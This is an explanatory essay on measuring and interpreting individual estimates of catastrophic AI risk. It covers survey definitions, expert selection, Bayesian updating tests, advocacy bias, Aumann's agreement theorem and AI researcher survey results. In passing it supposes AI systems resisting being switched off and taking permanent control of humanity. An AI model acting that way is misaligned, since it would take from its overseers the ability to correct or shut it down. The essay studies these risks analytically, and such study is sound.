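# How exposure and expertise shift individual estimates of catastrophic AI risk

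## What does a probability of AI catastrophe measure?

People who think about the dangers of artificial intelligence often sum up their view as p(doom), a nickname for the probability that AI will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. This probability is subjective because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. It measures how strongly one person expects such a disaster.

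Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ enormously, even among people who know the subject well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Those two are extreme cases, but whole groups also differ widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 informed people. The median worried participant started at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.1%, a 250-fold gap. To judge whether more study or a long argument with an informed opponent would narrow such gaps, and whether someone whose estimate moves has learned something or just given way, we first need to know what the number is a probability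 of.

### The event, the deadline and the conditions

In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic brought p(doom) to a mass audience, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected some of the estimates in circulation. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, without specifying a time frame. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates answer three different questions because they differ in the outcome or time frame they cover.

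Extinction is the narrowest outcome that researchers ask about. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting contests, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar and the institute report that the tournament defined AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000, and AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of living humans within five years. "AI catastrophe" has that meaning below, except where a study uses a different definition. At today's population, such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people, and humanity could still recover from it.

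Existential catastrophe is harder to define precisely. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is a reasonable concern, but it would be very hard to judge whether it had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used a more measurable definition, which covers extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million. This excludes a scenario that worries many people, in which AI systems take permanent control while the economy booms and a few billion humans live on under them.

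*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same phrase to question the audience of a book talk at Harvard. Severe disempowerment and AI catastrophe overlap, but neither includes every case of the other. An AI takeover that kills no one counts as severe disempowerment but not as an AI catastrophe. If someone used AI to help engineer a pandemic that killed a billion people, and the survivors rebuilt, that would be an AI catastrophe but neither extinction nor severe disempowerment.

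Some questions ask about far less severe events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from May to June 2026, that asked forecasters for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Someone can give an estimate that high and still put the chance of extinction at a fraction of a percent.

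| Study | Outcome | Time horizon | Conditions and answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, first version | AI advances lead to extinction or severe disempowerment | None | None; free choice of percentage |
| Grace and colleagues, second version | Same outcome, through human inability to control advanced AI | None | Names the cause; free choice of percentage |
| Grace and colleagues, third version | Same as the first version | Next 100 years | None; free choice of percentage |
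| 2022 tournament (Hadshar) | Over 10% of humans die within five years; separately, population below 5,000 | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | None; written reasons alongside the forecast |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | None |
| Kestin and Soares | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention"; seven answer bins |
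| Field | No probability; agreement with nine statements, such as that people overstate catastrophic risks | None | Five-point scale |

The bracketed condition in the Harvard survey, that governments don't step in, can change a person's answer substantially. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that governments step in, and puts the risk at 70% if they don't and 10% if they do. That person's overall estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, but the correct answer to Kestin and Soares's question is 70%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the condition may have raised their figures relative to the survey of AI researchers. Public statements often carry a similar condition. Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI's head of alignment, told readers in September 2026 that he expects a permanent loss of control *if* companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and readers can't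 infer his overall probability from that statement alone.

Answer formats also affect which changes of mind a survey can detect. The lowest bin at Harvard was "Under 5%", so a listener who dropped from 4% to 0.004% would have ticked the same box twice. In the middle of the scale, moving one bin could mean a change of 20 percentage points.

### Who counts as an expert?

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions about geopolitics and economics that resolved within months or a few years. Hadshar points out that there is little evidence that superforecasters stay accurate on technical subjects such as AI or over many decades. A domain expert is someone researchers recruited for their knowledge of the subject. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call the two groups generalists and specialists in *Subjective-probability forecasts of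 existential risk*.

Studies choose their "domain experts" differently, so a "gap between experts and superforecasters" can mean different things from one study to the next. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Rosenberg and colleagues found their worried experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger. Their sceptical group included two domain experts alongside nine superforecasters.

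Building AI systems, studying their safety and forecasting are different skills. People who build AI systems know what the systems can do and how fast that is changing, but many have never read an argument about why a system might resist being switched off. Safety researchers have read those arguments, but many chose the work because they already found them convincing, so it is hard to tell whether their knowledge led to their worry or their worry led to their knowledge. Forecasting skill consists largely of knowing how often dramatic predictions come true and adjusting estimates in small steps, and it requires no particular knowledge of neural networks.

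Field measured the first two skills separately, asking how well respondents knew machine-learning terms such as "Markov random fields" and safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as self-preservation. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. At Harvard, people rated their own exposure to the arguments on a scale whose highest level was "Expert level". This scale measures how much people say they have heard or read, and someone could score high on it without any of the three skills.

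### Why medians and means come apart

Most people in these samples give low numbers and a few give very high ones, so the average depends heavily on whether it is a median or a mean. If five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median, or middle answer, would be 5%. The mean would be 20%, mostly because of the person who answered 82%.

In a hypothetical survey of five people, the mean estimate is 20% and the median is 5%. If the most worried respondent hears a reassuring talk and drops from 82% to 32%, the mean halves to 10% and the median stays the same. If instead the middle respondent goes from 5% to 9%, the median nearly doubles while the mean rises only to 20.8%. The median can also shift without anyone changing their mind. If the two least worried people don't return the form, the median of the remaining three is 10%, and a headline could announce that concern had doubled.

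Real samples are skewed. In 2023, answers to the first version of the question from Grace and colleagues had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimates that US adults' median answer for the likelihood of extinction from AI is about 15%, while the most common answer would be about 1%, and it warns that the average can mislead. The tournament's organisers report medians. A geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, would suit numbers that differ by factors of a thousand, but a single zero makes the result zero, and some participants answered exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves those answers out, on the reasoning that nobody can be infinitely sure that humanity will survive and that these forecasters probably meant "astronomically low".

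The median estimate can stay the same even as the estimates of worried and unworried people diverge, so a study of how people's estimates change also needs the individual answers.

### Percentages and odds

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described a test that the institute ran alongside its tournament in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The institute first asked 912 college-educated members of the public for percentages. Their median was 2% for AI-caused human extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

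The researchers then surveyed the same group again, this time providing a list of reference probabilities and asking respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X". The list included the chance of a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), of a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and of a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000, although the researchers had offered no new argument or evidence about AI.

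People may not have meant either answer. They usually see percentages in forecasts of elections and rain, where most values lie between 5 and 95, and "1 in X" odds in lotteries. The test also changed both the format and the list of examples, so it can't show which had more effect. In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest reference probabilities, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggests that these respondents may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to convey that the risk is very low.

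There is also good reason not to treat the lower figures as the corrected ones. In Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 from non-anthropogenic causes alone was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's odds for extinction from *every* cause were about 600 times lower. AI's share of the risk was similar in both formats, with a median that was two-fifths of the total in percentages and half of it in odds. People seem to have had a rough idea of how AI ranked among the dangers but hardly any idea of how likely extinction was in absolute terms.

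When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the test on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues suspect that a similar effect could occur among AI researchers to some degree, though their expertise and training with numbers might reduce it. Comparing a group's answers to the same question before and after a talk is safer than comparing answers across formats, because any distortion from the format is present both times. But an absolute estimate, such as 2% or 5%, deserves little weight when it comes from people who have hardly thought about the matter.

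### What one number leaves out

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks the problem is more basic than format. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. His example is a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. A sensible guess for the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has one. The evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, because only one of the six faces certainly has one. A star remains possible on every face except the two blanks, which gives 4/6.

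Lohn calls the second quantity Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the third Plausibility, one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance. An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn recovers the ordinary probability as C / (C + N). A policymaker would want to know whether an estimate of 25% came from someone who thinks the matter well understood (0.25, 0.75, 0) or from someone who knows next to nothing and finds catastrophe almost entirely plausible (0.001, 0.003, 0.996).

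Lohn applies this to the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the worried group. If the sceptics' values are (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the worried group's are (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998), the formula returns 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group, even though both have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The groups would differ only over the strength of the case against catastrophe and over how much is unknown.

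The example is clever, but its result depends heavily on the formula that converts triplets into probabilities. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would turn the same triplets into roughly 25% and 50%, a much smaller gap. Nobody asked the two groups for triplets, so their real ones are unknown, though Lohn expects from the arguments they gave that their levels of Belief did differ. He also concedes that the rules for combining several experts' triplets can produce odd and conflicting results, and that people may be no better at stating Belief than at stating probability.

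The argument for keeping the number is that disagreement is even harder to see when people use only words. Karger wanted the tournament to make people's starting points "legible", so that a reader could say "I am much less concerned than the people in this report" and the argument could begin from there. In the same interview, he paraphrases an exchange in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and human extinction. When her interviewer asked whether the chance was zero, she put it at maybe 15%. Without the figure, most listeners would have counted her among the sceptics. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, who study numerical precision in forecasts, describe a more serious case. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, US military planners gave the operation a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray meant "not too good", but President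 Kennedy took the phrase as favourable.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. The answers would be very useful for interpreting a change in someone's estimate, because a newcomer who reads for a month and goes from 5% to 15% may have found evidence of danger, or may have learned how little anybody knows. Studies of AI risk rarely collect this information. Kestin and Soares come closest, as they asked people how confident they were in their estimate, from a pure guess to a firm, unchangeable view.

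### How researchers look for a change of mind

The simplest design is a cross-sectional survey, in which researchers question one sample of people once. It can show that people who know more give higher or lower estimates, but not that their knowledge caused the difference.

In a repeated cross-section, researchers put the same question to a new sample each time. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers are an example. In 2023, Grace and colleagues covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, and got about four times as many participants. If the median shifts between such surveys, AI researchers may have changed their minds, or different ones may have answered.

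A panel surveys the same people more than once, so any difference between rounds is a change in one person's probability, called an update. The 2022 tournament was a panel that ran from June to October. Participants first forecast in private, then discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues followed their 22 participants for eight weeks. The difficulty with panels is that forecasters also see news during the study, and may respond to a product launch instead of an opponent's argument.

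A before-and-after survey is a very short panel study around a single event. About 180 people came to the Harvard talk; 129 filled in the first survey, 113 filled in the second, and Kestin and Soares could match the responses of 89 people who did both. The short interval left little time for outside news to change people's answers. But no comparison group heard a different talk, and people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him.

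Field asked AI experts for their views before and after they read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three texts were warnings about technology. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a news article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Because nobody chose which text to read, a difference between the groups' shifts in views would suggest that the texts caused it, provided the groups were large enough. People did choose whether to take part, however, and 111 of the 1,090 people Field emailed answered.

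## How can learning be told from persuasion and selection?

A panel study can show that someone's estimate rose from 1% to 5%, but not why. The person may have learned something about AI or been swayed by a persuasive speaker. Two groups' estimates can also differ fivefold without anyone having changed their estimate, if worried people were more likely to join one of the groups. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, helps here because researchers can check whether people's estimates fit some of its consequences without knowing how dangerous AI is.

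### How far should evidence move an estimate?

The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In this form, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing the evidence if it isn't. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change a person's estimate of the risk.

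Someone whose estimate rises from 1% to 5% moves from odds of 1:99 to 1:19, which takes fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 99/19, or about 5.2. The same evidence, given the same weight, would move someone at 20% from odds of 1:4 to 5.2:4, or about 57%.

| Starting estimate | After evidence with a ratio of 5.2 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 |
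| 5% | 22% | 17 |
| 20% | 57% | 37 |
| 50% | 84% | 34 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 |

Percentage points therefore mislead. A reader who saw one group rise by 4 points and another by 37 would conclude that the second group was far more impressionable, even though both had responded identically. Equal point changes can also reflect different responses, since another group could rise 4 points by going from 50% to 54%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.17.

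The 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 project is a factor of 333 in odds. To reach the worried group's estimate, the median sceptic would need between three and four independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 5.2. The ratios multiply only if the pieces are independent, so ten articles about the same laboratory incident are worth little more than one.

### Why a shift should be hard to predict

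Someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly can't expect to end up more worried than they are now. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10% and is waiting for a safety test. The test has a 60% chance of finding trouble if AI is on course for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't.

The chance that the test finds trouble is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. If it does, the researcher's estimate rises to 0.06/0.24 = 25%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.04/0.76 = 5.3%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 10%, the same as the researcher's starting estimate.

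Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The researcher expects the estimate to drop a little about three times in four and to rise a lot otherwise, but can't expect it to rise on average. Anyone who is sure that a month of reading will take them from 10% to 25% already has a reason to say 25%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made this argument to people who expect to worry more about AI later.

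*Martingale Score* (2025) turned the rule into a test of whether a language model's starting belief predicts which way that belief later moves. For a Bayesian, the slope of that relationship is zero. A positive slope means that high estimates rise further and low ones fall further.

Applying the rule to an audience takes care because everyone hears the same thing. If a hundred people start at 10% and all learn that the safety test found trouble, all hundred should go to 25%. Their average rises by 15 points, and nobody has made a mistake. The rule concerns what a person expects on average across all the results they might have seen, and a single talk reports only one of them. A rise in the audience's average is suspicious only if the listeners could have predicted it beforehand, as they often could when the speaker is a well-known advocate.

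### How much changing of minds is too much?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used the martingale property to work out how much a Bayesian's beliefs should move. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. They measure uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is the squared error a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. It is 0.25 for someone at 50% and zero for someone who is sure. They show that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence is coming, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting surer.

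In the safety-test example, expected movement matches the expected reduction in uncertainty. The estimate moves by 0.15 with probability 0.24 and by about 0.047 with probability 0.76, so expected movement is 0.24 × 0.15² + 0.76 × 0.047², or about 0.007. Uncertainty starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and ends at 0.1875 if the test finds trouble or about 0.050 if it doesn't. The average final uncertainty is 0.083, so the expected reduction is also about 0.007.

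In the bad-news case, uncertainty more than doubles. A person who goes from 10% to 25% has learned something and become less sure of the answer. This is reasonable, and such changes only have to balance on average, over many of them.

The test doesn't require knowing the truth, so it seems well suited to questions about extinction. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. People who revised their forecasts a lot for one event tended to do the same for others, so excessive updating seems to be partly a personal trait. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, overreacting to news and forgetting one's starting point both produce too much movement, while underreaction and confirmation bias produce too little.

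In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial market data. If that carries over to AI risk, people may overreact to a moving anecdote and barely respond to a result that ought to change their minds.

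The movement test needs far more data than studies of AI risk usually have. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using its standard version unless the squared changes add up to at least 3. A person who goes from 2% to 5% contributes 0.0009, so it would take over three thousand such people to reach 3. The 89 matched listeners at Harvard would have had to shift by about 18 percentage points each to reach it.

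Careless answers also increase measured movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied both tests to AI agents, gives the correction: random error with variance σ² in each stated probability adds 2σ² to every measured step. An error with a standard deviation of five percentage points would add 0.005 per step, most of the 0.007 that the safety test should produce. The movement test detects a tendency to drift towards 50%, but Augenblick and Rabin point out that it would pass a group whose members all moved from 50% to 75% every time.

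### What an advocate leaves out

The result of the safety test was reported regardless of what it was, but a speaker who wants to convince an audience chooses what to report. The same true statement can then be much stronger or weaker evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

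If the speaker had picked those three flips before seeing them, each head doubles the odds, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 8/9, or 89%. If the speaker is reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. If the speaker is an advocate for heads who would name three heads at random whenever there were at least three, the listener learns only that at least three of the ten flips were heads. This happens nearly always with a coin that favours heads and 70% of the time with a coin that favours tails, so the odds rise by a factor of about 1.4 and the probability is 59%.

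A listener who knows that the speaker is an advocate should estimate how good a case that person would have made if the evidence were evenly balanced, and raise their probability only if the actual case is better. A reader suggested this benchmark in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose a listener at 5% thinks that a skilled speaker would give a talk this convincing with probability 0.9 if catastrophe is coming, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the listener should go to about 7%. A listener who took the talk at face value, with a ratio of 5.2, would go to 22%. A weak talk should lower the estimate, since a capable advocate who had good arguments would have used them.

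Many people don't correct for information they haven't been shown. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ran experiments in which the information participants received depended on whether it fitted their earlier signals, and a substantial fraction ignored what was missing. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes, and it was worse when those other people were more sophisticated. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave some of their 1,261 participants about half the relevant information on a hypothetical decision, and these participants tended to assume they had enough to judge it. None of these experiments concerned AI, but they are a reason to expect that people who hear one side for an hour will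 overreact.

Advocates can still teach people something. An ideal Bayesian has already worked out every consequence of what they know, so only new facts can change their beliefs. Real people haven't done this, so they can also learn from an argument that shows them a consequence they missed. A chess player who fails to see a forced mate learns something when a spectator points it out, even though every piece was in plain view. It doesn't matter whether the spectator has money on the game, because the player can check the moves.

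Some arguments about AI can give people good reason to raise their estimates without telling them any news. A person may know that companies are building systems that pursue goals, but may never have asked whether such a system would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Once someone raises the question, the person can examine each step of the argument for themselves. Their estimate may then rise because it now accounts for an argument they hadn't thought of before.

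A speaker's bias still matters because it can affect which arguments they include. An advocate can offer five sound steps in an argument that AI is dangerous and omit an equally sound reason to doubt the conclusion. Checking the five steps won't reveal the omission. Hearing an opposing advocate helps a great deal. Yudkowsky compares this to a trial, where someone has a motive to bring out each piece of evidence, though he adds that real questions often have more than two sides. He also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as selectively presented. Someone who knows the debate well, including their own side's best points, has no reason to imagine further hidden evidence in their favour. Discounting a one-sided case makes sense for newcomers, who have heard only that case and can't guess the opposing one.

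### Should two honest debaters end up agreeing?

If hearing both sides is useful, we might expect two informed opponents to converge once they have talked for long enough. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a version of this. If two people have the same prior (their probability before any evidence), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if they rest on entirely different information. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

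The proof starts with the set of situations that the two people's shared knowledge leaves open. The first person's information divides that set into parts, and their probability for the event is the same in every part, so it is also the event's probability across the whole set. The same is true of the second person. Since both use the same prior over the same set, their probabilities must be equal.

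Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

He then changes the example so that neither knows how many tosses the other had. One saw three heads and a tail, the other three tails and a head, and their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3. Each may suspect that the other's number rests on a single toss and give it less weight. They won't necessarily agree after one exchange, but the theorem implies that they eventually will if they keep revising and announcing their numbers.

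A conversation about AI is much like that second coin. When an opponent says 25%, you can't tell from the number whether it rests on a decade of study or an afternoon's reading. Lohn similarly complains that a single probability hides how much the person giving it knows. An hour of frank conversation also can't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Aumann constructed a case in which one person puts the probability at 1/2 and another at 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They still needn't agree, because one of them can't be sure that the other knows the figure he gave. People in a real debate also suspect each other of exaggerating for effect, and hardly anyone announces a revised probability after each remark.

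The shared prior is the hardest condition to meet. One debater may start from the record of past predictions of doom, nearly all of which failed, and the other from the fact that no species has ever built something cleverer than itself. They can't share these starting points as evidence, as they could the result of a coin toss. Aumann wrote that reconciling two people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if the difference is innate. He also noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. His colleague Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

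Even people who share a prior may go on disagreeing. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions in the proof that they must agree. One is that both people know, and know that the other knows, what their common prior is. Another is that it is common knowledge that both update as Bayesians. Lederman shows that if any one of the four is modestly weakened, the two can go on disagreeing even though each updates correctly. He thinks this is true of scientists who have argued in print for decades and jurors who have sincerely debated a case, since it would be strange to call them all irrational.

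A debate that ends with both sides where they started doesn't prove that anyone was stubborn, but both sides should be able to explain why they didn't move. For example, if a sceptic stays at exactly 0.1% after hearing a well-informed opponent's estimate of 25%, the sceptic is giving that opinion no weight.

### How a field can look convinced when nobody changed their mind

Suppose 1,000 students have views on AI risk before any of them studies it. One hundred put the risk at 20%, and 900 put it at 1%. Half of the first group go into AI safety, compared with 5% of the second. The field then has 50 people at 20% and 45 at 1%. Its median estimate is 20%, while the median among all the students is 1%, even though no one has learned anything or changed their mind.

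The median in this example is very sensitive to how much likelier worried students are to join the field. If they were eight times likelier instead of ten, they would be a minority of the field and its median would be 1%. The means are less sensitive, but selection still makes the field's mean (11%) nearly four times the students' (2.9%).

Most philosophers of religion are theists, apparently more because believers enter the field than because studying the arguments for God persuades people. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites a survey in which 72.3% of philosophers of religion were theists, against 11.6% of other philosophers. When De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion how their views had changed, 17 had gone from belief to nonbelief and 13 the other way. So few conversions, with slightly more away from belief than towards it, can't account for a theist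 majority. Over a third of respondents gave their religious identity or experience as a reason for entering the field. The net shift away from belief isn't evidence for atheism either, since there were many more believers who could change their minds, and De Cruz relied on volunteers' memories of how their views had changed.

The LessWrong post *the paradox of expert opinion* applies the same reasoning to AI safety and adds that the worried side will also have the most polished arguments, because people who found the idea silly did something else instead of spending years on a rebuttal. One commenter objected to the post's comparison with string theory, saying that physicists reliably come to agree once good evidence is available. That is a fair point about physics, where evidence can correct a field that began with a biased membership. Selection does the most damage where such evidence is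 unavailable, as with human extinction, which no decisive experiment can test.

Selection also happens among readers. If an argument that AI is dangerous has four steps, and 80% of readers accept each step independently of the others, only 41% will accept all four. The other 59% are a majority, but each of them rejected a step that most readers accept, so each critic looks eccentric to the readers who remain.

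Selection weakens the inference that experts hold a view because studying the subject led them to it. To support that inference, researchers need to know what the experts believed before they became experts. Selection does not make the safety researchers wrong, however. Biologists are surely more likely than other people to have accepted evolution before they studied biology, and evolution is true. Selection can also act in the opposite direction on AI developers, since someone who expects a technology to kill people has a good reason not to build it.

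### Five tests

Studies of AI risk can't observe learning directly, but some patterns are easier to explain by learning than by pressure or recruitment.

One useful experiment would randomly assign some listeners to an advocate of the danger and others to an equally able sceptic. If both talks move people equally far towards the speaker's view, an audience's shift after either talk alone is poor evidence about AI, because its direction depended on who was invited to speak. The listeners may still have learned something, since both sides can have good arguments. If one talk moves people much further, it may contain better arguments or simply have a better speaker. Researchers should compare the shifts in odds, because equal proportional changes in odds can look unequal in percentage points. From a start of 5%, tripling the odds gives 13.6%, a rise of 8.6 points, while dividing them by three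 gives 1.7%, a fall of 3.3 points.

When opponents debate in the same room and both sides move toward each other, this suggests that each had information the other lacked. Selection is unlikely to explain the movement if the same people answer throughout, but politeness or random error can. If researchers recruit people because they gave extreme answers, some of those answers were flukes, and the next ones will tend to be milder even without a debate. The amount of convergence also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. If a worried person drops from 40% to 30% while a sceptic stays at 1%, the gap shrinks by about a quarter in percentage points, but the worried person's odds are still 42 times the sceptic's, down from 66. A failure to converge is only weak evidence that the two sides didn't learn from each other, since reasonable people may have different priors.

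In principle, asking people again a few months after a talk is a simple way to find out whether a change in their estimates lasts. The wish to agree with a speaker who is present should fade quickly, so if an estimate falls back, the occasion probably inflated it. But people also forget sound arguments, and they can remember a slogan they hear every week. A comparison group is important because news in the meantime can also change estimates. The people who answer the follow-up survey may be those whom the talk impressed most.

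Asking people to restate the argument distinguishes understanding from deference. A good answer would name the step that changed their mind and give the best objection to it in terms an opponent would accept. People who can't do this may have responded to the speaker's confidence or credentials. Such deference can be reasonable, as it is for most patients, who believe a diagnosis they couldn't reconstruct. But a fluent restatement doesn't establish that the argument is sound or that it caused the change, since skilled debaters can restate arguments they reject.

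Only scoring people's later forecasts tests their beliefs against what happens. If people have learned how AI works and where it is heading, they should forecast more accurately than before, and more accurately than people without the same exposure, on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as what AI systems will be able to do or how governments will react. Researchers can score them by the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome. An improvement would be hard to attribute to charm or social pressure, but it might come from studying the technology rather than from the arguments about catastrophe. Questions about the same industry are also related, so a few dozen of them provide far fewer than a few dozen independent tests. And a person could become excellent at predicting next year's models but remain wrong by a factor of a hundred about the probability of extinction,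 which also depends on what AI systems would do with capabilities that none of them has yet.

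## How have specialists' estimates changed over the years?

Researchers have polled AI specialists since at least 2009, mostly asking when they expect machines to match people. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

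The best record of how specialists' estimates have changed comes from AI Impacts, a research group. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers almost the same questions several times since 2016, including one about outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2022 survey, it invited a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer critics of the surveys, puts the 2022 response rate at about 17%.

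The 2022 survey closed in August, a few months before the launch of ChatGPT. By the time of the next survey, in October 2023, GPT-4 was also out and many prominent researchers had signed open letters about the dangers of AI. This time Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find from six publication venues and offered each person $50. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a 15% response rate.

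All three surveys included a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", which the researchers define as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed such machines would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 AI Impacts added direct questions about AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment, and randomly assigned each respondent one version.

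| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| "Extremely good" long-run outcome | Median 20% | Median 10% | Median 10% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Same outcome, through human inability to control AI | Not asked | Median 10%, mean 20.5% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
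| Same outcome, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with an even chance that machines can do every occupation | Late 2130s | 2164 | 2116 |

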